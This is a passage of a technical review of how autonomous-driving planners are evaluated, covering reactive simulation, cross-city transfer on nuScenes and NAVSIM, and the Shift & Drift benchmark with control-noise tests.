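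*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM vehicles with SMART, a network trained on recorded traffic to predict each vehicle's next movement. SMART vehicles change lanes, react to cars beside them and sometimes stop at the roadside. Over eight seconds, their average distance from the real vehicles' recorded positions was 0.75 metres, compared with 9.60 metres for IDM vehicles. The study reports 14 planners, but one of these is the human's recorded path.

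On nuPlan's standard scenarios, almost every score fell. Planners trained by imitation lost 5.2 points on average, hybrids of rules and learning lost 3.3, and purely rule-based planners lost 2.0. On a harder set of 280 scenarios, imitation-trained planners lost 2.8 points on average, while the other two groups lost more than 4. The human's recorded path also lost 4 points on the standard scenarios, so the losses don't all come from bad driving.

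The order of the planners hardly changed on the standard scenarios, although Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic distorts the rankings. PDM-Closed fell from 93 to 89 but stayed near the top. CaRL, which learned by trial and error in the nuPlan simulator, fell from 93 to 90 and moved into first place. Near the bottom, PDM-Open overtook GC-PGP. These changes are much smaller than the reversal between open-loop and closed-loop tests.

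The order did change in lane changes through dense traffic. DTPP, a hybrid planner, scored 73 among IDM vehicles and 24 among SMART vehicles. GC-PGP and PlanCNN both fell from 61 to 0. The simple IDM planner fell only from 63 to 53 and scored highest among SMART vehicles, apparently because it didn't attempt manoeuvres that had become nearly impossible. But there were only ten scenarios at each traffic density, so a few collisions could change a score a lot. *nuPlan-R* (2025) also replaced IDM vehicles with learned ones, and found that this made learned planners' strengths in complex situations easier to see.

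### Testing a planner in another city

A high score on any of these tests is weak evidence that a planner will drive well in a new city, because researchers usually train and test on the same four cities. Dauner and colleagues state that they did not test planners in unseen towns. Karnchanachari and colleagues did so in one experiment, where they trained a version of Urban Driver only on Las Vegas and tested it in all four cities.

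| Test city | Open-loop | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Closed-loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 91 | 57 | 57 |
| Boston | 57 | 49 | 50 |
| Pittsburgh | 41 | 39 | 32 |
| Singapore | 28 | 23 | 18 |

All three tests show a loss and put Singapore last, which Karnchanachari and colleagues attribute to its left-hand traffic. The size of the loss depends on the test. In Boston, the planner lost 37% of its Las Vegas score in the open-loop test but only 12% in reactive simulation. One likely reason is that the open-loop score penalises every departure from local drivers' choices, even a harmless one. Another is that the planner already drove poorly in Las Vegas, so its closed-loop score had less room to fall. Measuring how much of either loss comes from the move would require a native reference, a planner trained in Boston.

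Open-loop tests can also hide a failure to transfer. A network that only continues the car's current motion would probably score about as well in a new city as in the old one, since cars keep moving in much the same way everywhere. The small drop in score would look like good transfer, even though the network couldn't drive in either city.

NAVSIM's score would catch more of this, because a path that runs off an unfamiliar road scores zero. Pseudo-simulation would also show whether the planner can recover from a poor position on that road. Neither would show how well the planner deals with local drivers over a longer stretch. That requires a reactive simulator with realistic local traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues trained SMART on nuPlan's recordings, so its vehicles drive like those in nuPlan's four cities. Researchers testing a planner for Munich, for example, would need traffic that behaves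 like Munich's.

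## Boston to Singapore: camera-based planners in an unseen city

The planner that Karnchanachari and colleagues trained only on Las Vegas received a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users. A planner that works from camera images must also recognise lanes, signs and vehicles on streets that look different from those in its training data. Many published scores for such planners come from the Boston and Singapore scenes of nuScenes, but they are poor evidence of how a planner performs on unfamiliar streets, because most of the test drives follow the same roads as the training drives.

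### Test drives on training roads

The standard nuScenes split keeps each recorded drive entirely in training, validation or testing. This works for testing whether a network can find other cars, because those have moved by the next drive. But lanes and kerbs stay where they are, and nuScenes covers only about 5 square kilometres, so the recording cars repeatedly drove the same streets.

In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) found a training sample within 5 metres of 79.4% of the validation samples and 85.5% of the test samples. In Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six US cities, the figures are 45.0% and 41.9%.

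To measure how much the overlap helps, they retrained networks for online mapping, which draws nearby lane lines, road edges and pedestrian crossings from current sensor data without a stored map. They drew new splits in which the training and test areas lay in different parts of the same cities, with a similar mix of residential, commercial and industrial streets. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rises as more elements are drawn within 0.5 to 1.5 metres of their true position. On these splits, the score of the best camera-based network, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. When whole cities of Argoverse 2 were missing from the training data, its score averaged 45.5.

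The networks had partly memorized the streets. After training on the standard split, one drew a side road that no camera could see and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. After training on the separated areas, it drew neither. Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the standard split and by at most 0.7 on the separated one. The extra hours of Town01 driving had a similar effect in the NoCrash experiments.

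A street can be new to a network and still have a familiar shape, like an ordinary four-way junction. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, separated the two effects. For each validation sample, they measured the distance to the nearest training sample and how closely its road layout matched the most similar layout in the training data. They then compared samples within 5 metres of a training sample with samples further away, and chose the two groups so that their layouts were equally familiar. Their score for memorised places is

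O = (M_far − M_close) / M_close

where M is the median distance between the lines that the network drew and the true ones. On nuScenes, MapTRv2's error was 25% larger in places away from the training samples, and the error of another network, MapQR, was 57% larger. Errors also grew as the layouts became less familiar, even when all the samples came from new places.

Hubbertz and colleagues then split Argoverse 2 by layout instead of location. MapTRv2 scored 34 on this split, compared with 64 on the standard split and 50 and 58 on two geographically disjoint ones. Unfamiliar streets in a known city are therefore probably an easier test than a new city, where road shapes may change too. Both studies tested mapping networks. A planner only has to output a path, so it may gain less from memorised streets, but neither study measured this.

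### Training in one city only

Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained planners on one nuScenes city and tested them on the other without further training. Boston supplied 390 training scenes (2.1 hours of driving) and 77 test scenes, and Singapore 310 training scenes (1.7 hours) and 73 test scenes.

The experiment used LAW, a planner that outputs the car's path for the next three seconds. During training, LAW also predicts how its internal description of the scene will change as the car moves. The experiment varied only the image encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into numbers for the rest to use. LAW's usual encoder is Swin, pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The results with Swin are below, where position error is the average distance between the planned path and the human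 driver's over the three seconds.

| Trained on | Tested on | Position error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.60 m | 0.32% |
| Boston | Singapore | 5.86 m | 6.19% |
| Singapore | Singapore | 0.87 m | 0.58% |
| Singapore | Boston | 1.11 m | 0.62% |

The Boston-trained planner made severe errors in Singapore, while the Singapore-trained planner performed only slightly worse in Boston. All of these tests are open-loop, so the collision rate counts planned paths that would have hit a recorded road user.

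Singapore's driving on the left can't fully explain the 5.86-metre error. The planner was already off by 3.55 metres after one second, which is about the width of a lane, and no car changes lanes that quickly. It must also have misjudged speeds badly or planned paths that no car could drive. Continuing at the current speed would have worked far better, since Zhai and colleagues' small network, which used no camera input, had an average error of 0.29 metres on the usual nuScenes test scenes from both cities.

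At least one other camera-based planner transferred far better from Boston to Singapore. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a collision rate of 0.211% in Singapore for a Boston-trained planner fitted with its method. Studies calculate this rate in slightly different ways, but that can hardly explain a thirtyfold difference. The tenfold rise in error was measured for LAW with one encoder, and other camera-based planners may lose much less performance between these two cities.

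### Encoders pretrained without labels

Labelled photographs teach an encoder to tell a dog from a teapot, which may be poor preparation for reading a street. In self-supervised pretraining, the network learns from unlabelled images by solving a task that the images themselves supply. Naeinian and colleagues tested three methods:

- MAE hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels.
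- I-JEPA also hides parts of an image, but trains the network to predict a compressed description of them, so it doesn't have to reproduce every leaf or brick.
- DINOv2 trains the network to give matching descriptions of differently cropped and altered versions of the same image.

For each method, they used a publicly available encoder pretrained on general photographs. They also pretrained a smaller encoder on nuScenes images, once with square images and once with wide ones that kept the cameras' proportions. While training the planner, they either froze the encoder's weights or let them change (fine-tuning). This gave 18 self-supervised encoders. The table shows position errors in metres for Swin and some of the others.

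| Encoder | Boston → Boston | Boston → Singapore | Singapore → Singapore | Singapore → Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 0.60 | 5.86 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| I-JEPA, photographs, frozen | 0.60 | 5.87 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| I-JEPA, photographs, fine-tuned | 0.59 | 3.61 | 0.73 | 5.60 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes square, frozen | 0.61 | 4.05 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes wide, frozen | 0.79 | 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
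| MAE, nuScenes wide, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 3.50 | 1.65 | 2.92 |
| DINOv2, photographs, fine-tuned | 2.38 | 3.50 | 3.69 | 3.80 |

After training on Boston, the frozen I-JEPA encoder pretrained on wide nuScenes images had the best result in Singapore, with an error of 0.95 metres and a collision rate of 0.49%. The fine-tuned version of the same encoder had an error of 1.24 metres. The other 16 self-supervised encoders all had errors of at least 3.5 metres, including one that differed from the best only in using square images. The evidence that self-supervised pretraining helps transfer from Boston to Singapore therefore comes from two closely related encoders. The abstract of the June 2026 version of *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* is more cautious than the March one. It gives no ratios and reports large reductions for only some of the driving-specific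 methods.

The gain may also come partly from pretraining on images of Singapore. Naeinian and colleagues pretrained their own encoders on nuScenes driving sequences and don't state that they left out the test city. If they included it, the transfer was not strictly zero-shot. Unlabelled images from a new city are easy to collect, so pretraining on them might be a useful way to prepare a planner, but it doesn't test how the planner performs in a city it has no data from.

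### Choosing what to divide by

Naeinian and colleagues measure transfer with an error ratio:

R = E(source → target) / E(source → source)

E is the position error or the collision rate, and the arrow points from the training city to the test city. A ratio of 1 means the planner does equally well in both cities. For Swin, moving from Boston to Singapore gives a ratio of 5.86 / 0.60 = 9.8 for position error and 19.3 for collision rate. For the best I-JEPA encoder, the ratios are 1.20 and 0.75.

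The ratio compares errors on two different sets of test scenes, and one set may be harder than the other. A native reference, here a planner with the same encoder trained on Singapore, shows how much this matters. The ratio splits into two factors:

E(B → S) / E(B → B) = [E(B → S) / E(S → S)] × [E(S → S) / E(B → B)]

For Swin, the Boston-to-Singapore error ratio of 9.8 is the product of two factors, 6.7 and 1.45. The first compares the Boston-trained planner with a Singapore-trained planner on the same Singapore scenes. The second compares each planner's error in its own city, and it is above 1 because the Singapore-trained planner's error was larger. In the other direction the second factor is below 1, so the reported Singapore-to-Boston ratio of 1.28 becomes 1.85 when the comparison is with the Boston-trained planner in Boston.

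According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), scores for how closely a policy's driving resembles human driving depend on the city, so researchers should not compare them between cities.

Dividing by the error in the training city also makes planners that are bad in both cities look good. The fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder, trained on Singapore, had an error of 3.69 metres there and 3.80 metres in Boston. Its ratio of 1.03 is nearly perfect, although 6.8% of its planned paths in Boston led to a collision. Errors of about this size recur throughout the study. Of the nine errors that Naeinian and colleagues report for LAW with encoders trained from random weights, five lie between 3.64 and 3.81 metres. One likely explanation is that these planners make little use of the images and output much the same path whatever the scene. Such planners would have a near-perfect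 ratio despite being useless in both cities.

A planner trained in the target city is a useful reference only if its training went well. In Singapore, the frozen I-JEPA encoder with wide images had an error of 0.95 metres after training on Boston and 2.50 metres after training on Singapore itself. The higher error more likely came from unstable training than from the Singapore scenes, because the same encoder with square images reached 0.71 metres when trained on those scenes. A supplementary table gives a different error for the Singapore-trained planner with wide images, 4.52 metres. Some in-city figures in that table are identical to the cross-city figures for the same planners, which suggests a copying mistake.

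When a native planner fails, one option is to divide every error by the best native result from any encoder in the target city, which is 0.70 metres in Singapore and 0.59 metres in Boston. The table compares the three choices.

| Encoder and move | Error | Divided by error in training city | Divided by native, same encoder | Divided by best native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Boston → Singapore | 5.86 m | 9.8 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
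| Swin, Singapore → Boston | 1.11 m | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| I-JEPA wide, frozen, Boston → Singapore | 0.95 m | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned, Singapore → Boston | 3.80 m | 1.0 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

The last column is the only one in which DINOv2 scores badly and I-JEPA gets a believable score. But the in-city tests used the official validation scenes, and about 80% of these are within 5 metres of a training sample. This overlap may have made the native planners' errors too small, and therefore every ratio in the last two columns too large. To remove this advantage, researchers would have to train the native planner on other streets in the target city.

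*CityGen* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which models are trained on all the Singapore scenes in nuScenes and tested on all the Boston scenes. It uses a model trained on all of nuScenes, which covers both cities, as an approximate upper limit. If that model's training data include the Boston test scenes, memorisation raises the limit.

### The harder direction

Naeinian and colleagues conclude that moving from Boston to Singapore is consistently harder than the reverse, and they suggest that planners trained on right-hand traffic are poorly matched to Singapore. But a Singapore-trained planner also has to change sides in Boston, so the change can explain why performance drops in both directions but can't by itself explain why moving to Singapore is harder.

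Which move looks harder also depends on the measure. By the paper's ratio, moving to Singapore was harder than moving to Boston for 17 of the 19 encoders, counting Swin. Dividing instead by the error of the native planner with the same encoder reduces that count to four. Most planners had a larger error in Singapore than in Boston when trained and tested in the same city, which makes the move to Singapore look worse under the paper's ratio and the move to Boston look worse under the native comparison.

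The comparison is safer if limited to the five of 19 encoders that had in-city errors below 1 metre in both Boston and Singapore. With four of these, the Boston-trained planner had an error of 3.9 to 5.9 metres in Singapore, while the Singapore-trained planner had an error of 0.6 to 1.1 metres in Boston. With the fifth, a fine-tuned I-JEPA encoder pretrained on photographs, the Singapore-trained planner had the larger error, at 5.60 metres in Boston compared with 3.61 metres for the Boston-trained planner in Singapore. The same encoder with frozen weights did worse in Singapore than in Boston, so a change in training settings can reverse the asymmetry.

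The range of streets in the training data may contribute. The Singapore recordings come from three separate districts and the Boston recordings from one area, so a Singapore-trained planner may have learned from more varied roads despite having fewer scenes. Naeinian and colleagues didn't test this or separate the effect of the city from the effects of weather, lighting and season.

### Four cities on NAVSIM

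They repeated the experiment on NAVSIM, which scores four-second paths in recordings from four cities. The planner was TransFuser, which combines cameras with a laser scanner and usually uses ResNet34, another network pretrained on ImageNet labels, as its image encoder. The table, called a transfer matrix, shows the planner's average score (PDMS, out of 100) for each pair of training and test cities.

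| Trained on | Training hours | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

For each training city, Naeinian and colleagues average the scores in the three cities missing from training. Training in Boston gives the highest mean, 56.8, and training in Singapore gives the lowest, 48.9. They attribute Singapore's result to its small amount of data and to left-hand traffic.

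These means average over different cities. Las Vegas was the easiest city for every planner in the table, and it counts towards every mean except the Las Vegas planner's, which is 55.8. The Las Vegas planner did better than the Boston planner in both Pittsburgh and Singapore, where neither had trained. The means also understate how far the Singapore planner lagged behind the Boston planner. Its mean is only 8 points lower, but it scored about 14 points lower on average in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh.

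The cities supplied different amounts of training data, which makes it hard to attribute any of these results to geography. Las Vegas supplied more than 12 times as many hours of driving as Singapore. In Singapore, the locally trained planner scored lowest, behind three planners trained only on right-hand traffic. The planner trained on all four cities scored 59.9 there, 15 points more than the best single-city planner. Most of that gain may have come from the six hours of Singapore driving or from the variety of the other three cities. Testing a planner trained on those three cities together would have separated these explanations, but the study trained planners only on single cities or on all four.

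Self-supervised encoders helped mainly when the planner had no laser scanner. In a camera-only version of TransFuser, the frozen MAE encoder pretrained on square nuScenes images raised the mean score in unseen cities for every training city:

| Trained on | ResNet34, cameras only | MAE, cameras only | ResNet34, with laser scanner | MAE, with laser scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 54.0 | 59.2 | 56.8 | 54.0 |
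| Las Vegas | 52.1 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Pittsburgh | 56.8 | 61.3 | 55.7 | 56.6 |
| Singapore | 48.1 | 51.5 | 48.9 | 33.8 |

With the laser scanner, the same encoder gained about a point for two training cities but lost 3 for Boston and 15 for Singapore. The pretraining images also came from two of the four test cities, because nuScenes was recorded in Boston and Singapore.

### Single runs and small test sets

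Naeinian and colleagues trained each planner once and acknowledge that they didn't measure how results vary with the random seed. Changing only the seed made a large difference to the success rates of Codevilla and colleagues' CARLA policies. Similar variation could account for a gain of 3 to 5 points on NAVSIM. The gap between 0.95 and 5.86 metres on nuScenes is harder to attribute to chance, but the native planner's error of 2.50 metres suggests that single runs can fail badly.

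The test sets are also small. The nuScenes tests have about 75 scenes per city, and NAVSIM has only 13 for Singapore, which cover just over an hour of driving. The 19 TransFuser planners trained on all four cities score between 59.9 and 73.7 in Singapore and between 85.5 and 90.3 in Las Vegas, which has 50 test scenes. Either the choice of encoder matters more in Singapore or 13 scenes are too few for a stable score.

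Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, controlled for the amount of data and the seed, though in a model that doesn't drive. The model learns without labels to predict how a traffic scene will develop, and its surprise score measures how far off the prediction was. Jaiswal trained it on 63,000 scenarios, either from nuPlan alone or from nuPlan and Argoverse 2 combined, with three seeds each. On held-out Argoverse 2 scenarios from Miami and Austin, the average surprise was 0.273 for nuPlan alone and 0.228 for the mixture, a gap much larger than the spread between seeds. Training on 200,000 scenarios from Argoverse 2 alone gave 0.264, worse than the mixture despite three times the data.

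The mixture's advantage over nuPlan alone could come partly from including the dataset that supplied the test scenarios, which share its sensors and recording style. That can't explain the mixture's advantage over the larger Argoverse 2 set, so variety probably helped too.

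## From nuPlan's cities to Germany and San Francisco: the Shift & Drift benchmark

When a camera-based planner fails in an unfamiliar city, the cause may be errors in perception or poor driving decisions. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) ruled out perception errors by testing only planners that receive a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users. The researchers, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, ran five planners built for nuPlan's four cities in closed-loop simulation at four sites in Germany and one in San Francisco. None of the planners had trained on data from these sites.

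On nuPlan's own test scenarios, four of the five planners scored between 90 and 94 out of 100 in non-reactive simulation. In the new locations, the same four scored between 37 and 73, so a high nuPlan score was a poor predictor of transfer. A separate part of the benchmark adds random errors to the car's controls to measure how well each planner recovers from state drift.

### From drone footage to test drives

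The new scenes come from a drone-recorded dataset presented in *Highly Accurate and Diverse Traffic Data* (Dhaouadi, Meier and colleagues, 2025). It contains about 15 hours of traffic and more than 175,000 paths, including 140,000 pedestrian paths. A drone can record a cyclist whom a parked van would hide from a car. This is useful in closed-loop tests because a planner may leave the original driver's path and reach a spot the car's sensors never covered. With recordings from a car, the simulator might wrongly show an empty road there.

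Canevaro and colleagues converted the drone data into nuPlan's format and cut it into 18-second windows, each overlapping the next by 6 seconds. Each window provides 3 seconds of history and 15 seconds for the test drive. The recordings had no test car, so the software selected recorded vehicles for the planner to replace. It created a separate scenario for every vehicle that was not a truck, exceeded 1 metre per second at some point, and never overlapped another road user's outline.

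The researchers then replayed each chosen driver's recorded movements in the simulator and discarded the scenario if the driver caused a collision, left the road or made too little progress. A person inspected the remaining scenarios and corrected the routes where necessary. This left 1,182 scenarios, but fewer separate situations, because one window can appear several times with a different car under test.

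Each "city" is a single site. The table gives the non-reactive closed-loop scores. PDM-Closed is the rule-based planner that topped the earlier nuPlan comparison. PlanTF, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner learned by imitating nuPlan's drivers, and PLUTO also refines its paths with hand-written rules. CaRL learned by trial and error in the nuPlan simulator.

| Site | Scenarios | Human's recorded path | PDM-Closed | PlanTF | PLUTO | Diffusion Planner | CaRL |
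|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan's four cities | 1,118 | 96 | 93 | 84 | 93 | 90 | 94 |
| Sindelfingen (car park) | 490 | 88 | 27 | 29 | 12 | 49 | 74 |
| Munich (crowded city centre) | 205 | 90 | 57 | 29 | 46 | 22 | 58 |
| Stuttgart (T-junction without lights) | 206 | 97 | 60 | 41 | 55 | 32 | 73 |
| Berlin (main road, 50 km/h limit) | 101 | 85 | 55 | 44 | 62 | 27 | 73 |
| San Francisco (steep junction without lights) | 180 | 94 | 78 | 40 | 60 | 37 | 86 |
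| All five new sites | 1,182 | 91 | 48 | 34 | 37 | 37 | 73 |

The imitation-trained planners lost 58% to 60% of their home scores, PDM-Closed lost 48% and CaRL lost 23%. The largest drop that Canevaro and colleagues highlight was Diffusion Planner's in Munich, from 89.9 to 21.5. The drone dataset doesn't yet include traffic light states, so the benchmark can't test whether planners stop at red lights in unfamiliar places.

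### Colliding and standing still

Canevaro and colleagues conclude that the imitation-trained planners tend to fail dangerously, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed fails by being too cautious, and CaRL loses a little of both safety and progress. Their detailed results support this for PDM-Closed and CaRL, but only partly for the imitation-trained planners.

| Planner | Scenarios without an at-fault collision | Scenarios with at least 20% of the human's progress | Average progress compared with the human |
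|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 89% | 67% | 50% |
| PlanTF | 86% | 52% | 36% |
| PLUTO | 89% | 53% | 39% |
| Diffusion Planner | 79% | 63% | 49% |
| CaRL | 89% | 91% | 83% |

PLUTO avoided collisions as often as PDM-Closed and CaRL, and PlanTF was only three points behind. The main problem with both PLUTO and PlanTF was that they hardly moved. nuPlan's formula gives zero for too little progress, and for this reason alone both scored zero in almost half of the scenarios. Of the three, only Diffusion Planner was clearly less safe than the others, causing a collision in about a fifth of its drives. CaRL's record isn't good in absolute terms either, since it caused a collision in 11% of its drives, which lasted only 15 seconds each.

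In one scenario, the car had to turn right through a crowd of pedestrians. Diffusion Planner and PDM-Closed drove on and hit someone, PLUTO and CaRL gave way, and PlanTF never committed to the turn. In another, parked vehicles blocked the lane, and CaRL passed them on the opposite side while most of the others got stuck. All five planners failed in the densest crowd.

Some of the difficulty in crowds comes from the simulator. Even in reactive simulation, pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements, whereas people in a real crowd wait or step aside when a car creeps forward. A planner that arrives a second later than the human driver did may therefore find the gap closed. The human's recorded path avoids this problem in non-reactive simulation because its timing always matches the recorded movements.

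### The weight of one car park

The Sindelfingen scenarios, 41% of the total, are set in a car park, where planners that learned to drive on streets can be expected to struggle. Averaging over only the other 692 scenarios changes the results.

| Planner | All 1,182 scenarios | Without Sindelfingen |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 48 | 63 |
| PlanTF | 34 | 38 |
| PLUTO | 37 | 54 |
| Diffusion Planner | 37 | 29 |
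| CaRL | 73 | 72 |

CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed shrinks from 24.5 points to about 9, and in Munich the two score almost the same. PLUTO and Diffusion Planner are almost tied overall, but PLUTO leads by 25 points when the Sindelfingen car park is excluded. Sindelfingen was Diffusion Planner's best new site and PLUTO's worst site by far.

The benchmark has only one site per city, so the scores can't show how much Germany adds to the difficulty. Munich differs from nuPlan's cities in its street layout, its local driving habits and above all its number of pedestrians. Canevaro and colleagues list separating these factors as future work. Cars drive on the right in Germany, as in nuPlan's three American cities, so the benchmark doesn't include the switch to driving on the left that complicates a move to Singapore.

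### Fitting the thresholds to human drivers

The closed-loop score depends on thresholds, such as how far a car may stray off the road before its score drops to zero. Canevaro and colleagues loosened several of nuPlan's default thresholds for the new sites, because driving safely through dense crowds can require smaller gaps or a brief departure from the lane. To check this choice, they scored the human drivers' recorded paths with the default thresholds, and the score fell from about 90 to 65, mostly because of manoeuvres that were safe in reality.

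The default rule for time to collision shows why looser limits were reasonable. It requires the car to be at least one second from hitting anything at its current speed. A car moving through a crowd at 5 km/h covers 1.4 metres in a second, so it breaks the rule when a pedestrian is one metre ahead, although it can easily stop. The benchmark lowers the minimum to 0.5 seconds and raises the limits on acceleration, braking and driving against the traffic.

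The larger allowance for leaving the drivable area is harder to justify. It went from 0.3 to 3 metres, close to the width of a lane. With this allowance, the five planners passed the drivable-area test in 98% to 100% of non-reactive scenarios. *G2DP* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) converted the same drone recordings into 411 scenarios and describes no loosened thresholds. There, PDM-Closed passed the test in 69% of scenarios and Diffusion Planner in 49%, while the human drivers always passed. The two sets of scenarios differ, but the 3-metre allowance is the most likely reason for a gap this large. If so, Shift & Drift misses many cases in which a planner drives onto the pavement or verge.

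The human's path also gives a rough measure of how hard the scenarios are. It scored 96 on nuPlan's scenarios and 91 on the new ones, so under the loosened thresholds the new scenarios are not much harder for a person. But a human driver knows far more than any planner trained on nuPlan, so a native reference (a planner trained on these sites) would better show what was achievable. The data to train one exists, since Dhaouadi and colleagues' recordings are the basis of another benchmark, DeepUrban, which is divided into training and validation data. *HYPE* (2025) uses that division to test a planner.

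### A misleading human score in reactive traffic

In reactive simulation at the new sites, the human's recorded path scored 71.6 and CaRL scored 70.3. These close scores don't show that CaRL drove nearly as well as a person, because the simulation lowers the human score. The other vehicles follow the IDM formula and leave their recorded paths, but the human's path stays fixed, so the human's car sometimes hits them. The human's path avoided at-fault collisions in 78% of reactive scenarios, compared with 100% of non-reactive ones.

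*nuPlan-R* directly supports this explanation. On a standard nuPlan test set, replacing the IDM vehicles with learned ones raised the score of the human's path from 75.9 to 94.3. Planners can also score higher than the human's path in reactive simulation. In Berlin, the human's path scored 58, while CaRL scored 74 and PLUTO 77.

CaRL's lead is much smaller in reactive traffic, where PLUTO's score rose from 37 to 63 and PLUTO made enough progress in 83% of scenarios, up from 53%. PDM-Closed, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner all scored between 49 and 50. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that IDM vehicles leave PLUTO more room than the recorded drivers did. More realistic traffic might change the order again. On the harder of *nuPlan-R*'s two test sets, switching to vehicles controlled by a learned model raised PlanTF's score from 60 to 73 and lowered PDM-Closed's from 75 to 67.

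### Why CaRL lost less

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained their planner by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Their reward at each time step is

rₜ = RCₜ · Πp − T

Here RCₜ is the percentage of the route the car completes in that step, and each factor p lies between 0 and 1, falling below 1 for a lesser fault such as speeding. T is a penalty of 1 for a major fault, meaning a collision or running a red light. A major fault also ends the drive, so the car can't earn anything more. If the car completes 0.5% of its route in a step with a speeding factor of 0.8, it earns 0.4.

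nuPlan's score likewise rewards progress and drops to zero after a serious fault. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately chose a reward whose best policy is also the best under the benchmark's own measure. CaRL therefore practised for roughly the quantity that this test measures, while PlanTF and Diffusion Planner practised reproducing human paths. That is partly an advantage in the exam and partly a sensible way to train, because a car should make progress without hitting anyone in any city.

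A close match with the score can't be the whole explanation, because PDM-Closed also chooses its paths with a formula much like nuPlan's score and still lost almost half its score. Canevaro and colleagues point to two other differences. CaRL's random exploration took it into situations that no human demonstrated, where it learned to recover, and it trained in both reactive and non-reactive traffic. They acknowledge that they could not separate these causes because they tested only one reinforcement-learning planner.

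There is some evidence from a second planner of this kind, GIGAFLOW, which learned entirely by driving among copies of itself on maps from the CARLA simulator, without any nuPlan data. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner et al., 2026) lists its score in nuPlan's reactive simulation as 93.8, slightly above CaRL's 93.1. This is also a transfer to unfamiliar cities, although GIGAFLOW needed about a trillion training samples, compared with a billion for CaRL's best version.

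### Random errors in the controls

A real car never carries out a command exactly. Its tyres may slip, its wheels may be slightly out of line, or a crosswind may push it sideways. To imitate such errors, Canevaro and colleagues added noise to two commands at every simulation step, the acceleration and the rate at which the steering angle changes.

The simpler kind of noise is independent from one step to the next:

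applied command = planner's command + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

At the strongest of three levels, σ is 1.5 m/s² for acceleration and 0.3 radians per second (about 17 degrees per second) for steering. The errors are equally likely to push in either direction, so they partly cancel.

The other kind is correlated over time, so that an error persists for a while before fading. It follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model for a quantity that random pushes keep moving away from zero and that keeps drifting back. The error x changes at each step by

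xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − θ·xₖ·Δt + σ·√Δt·εₖ

where Δt is the length of a step, εₖ is a fresh random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and θ is 2 per second. At ten steps a second, each error keeps 80% of the previous one and adds something new. The correlation fades over about half a second.

With the same σ, correlated noise is about half as large as independent noise at any given moment, because its standard deviation settles near σ/√(2θ), or σ/2. But it does more damage because it keeps pushing in the same direction. At the strongest noise level, ten seconds without speed correction would typically leave the car's speed off by about 1.5 m/s with independent noise and about 2.3 m/s with correlated noise.

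The table shows non-reactive scores without noise and at the strongest level of each kind of noise, averaged over three random seeds. The loss columns compare correlated noise with no noise.

| Planner | nuPlan: none | Independent | Correlated | Loss | New sites: none | Independent | Correlated | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 76 | 70 | 24% | 48 | 41 | 41 | 15% |
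| PlanTF | 84 | 52 | 43 | 49% | 34 | 29 | 23 | 32% |
| PLUTO | 93 | 68 | 63 | 32% | 37 | 31 | 30 | 19% |
| Diffusion Planner | 90 | 63 | 53 | 41% | 37 | 33 | 30 | 20% |
| CaRL | 94 | 88 | 87 | 7% | 73 | 70 | 69 | 5% |

On nuPlan's own scenarios, the weakest independent noise lowered every planner's score by less than three points, but differences between the planners appeared as the noise grew. In one example with strong correlated noise, Diffusion Planner slowly drifted from the centre of its lane into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed centred. PDM-Closed was more robust than the three imitation-trained planners because it follows the lane's centreline by rule, even though their training had included some artificially displaced starting positions.

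CaRL may have had a special advantage here too. The other planners output a path, which nuPlan's controller converts into acceleration and steering, while CaRL's network outputs acceleration and steering directly. During training, the simulator executed random variations of those outputs, so CaRL had practised with noise added at nearly the same point as in the benchmark. The result shows that this training protects against small control errors. Other disturbances, such as a sensor delay, might affect CaRL more.

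### Do noise and new places compound?

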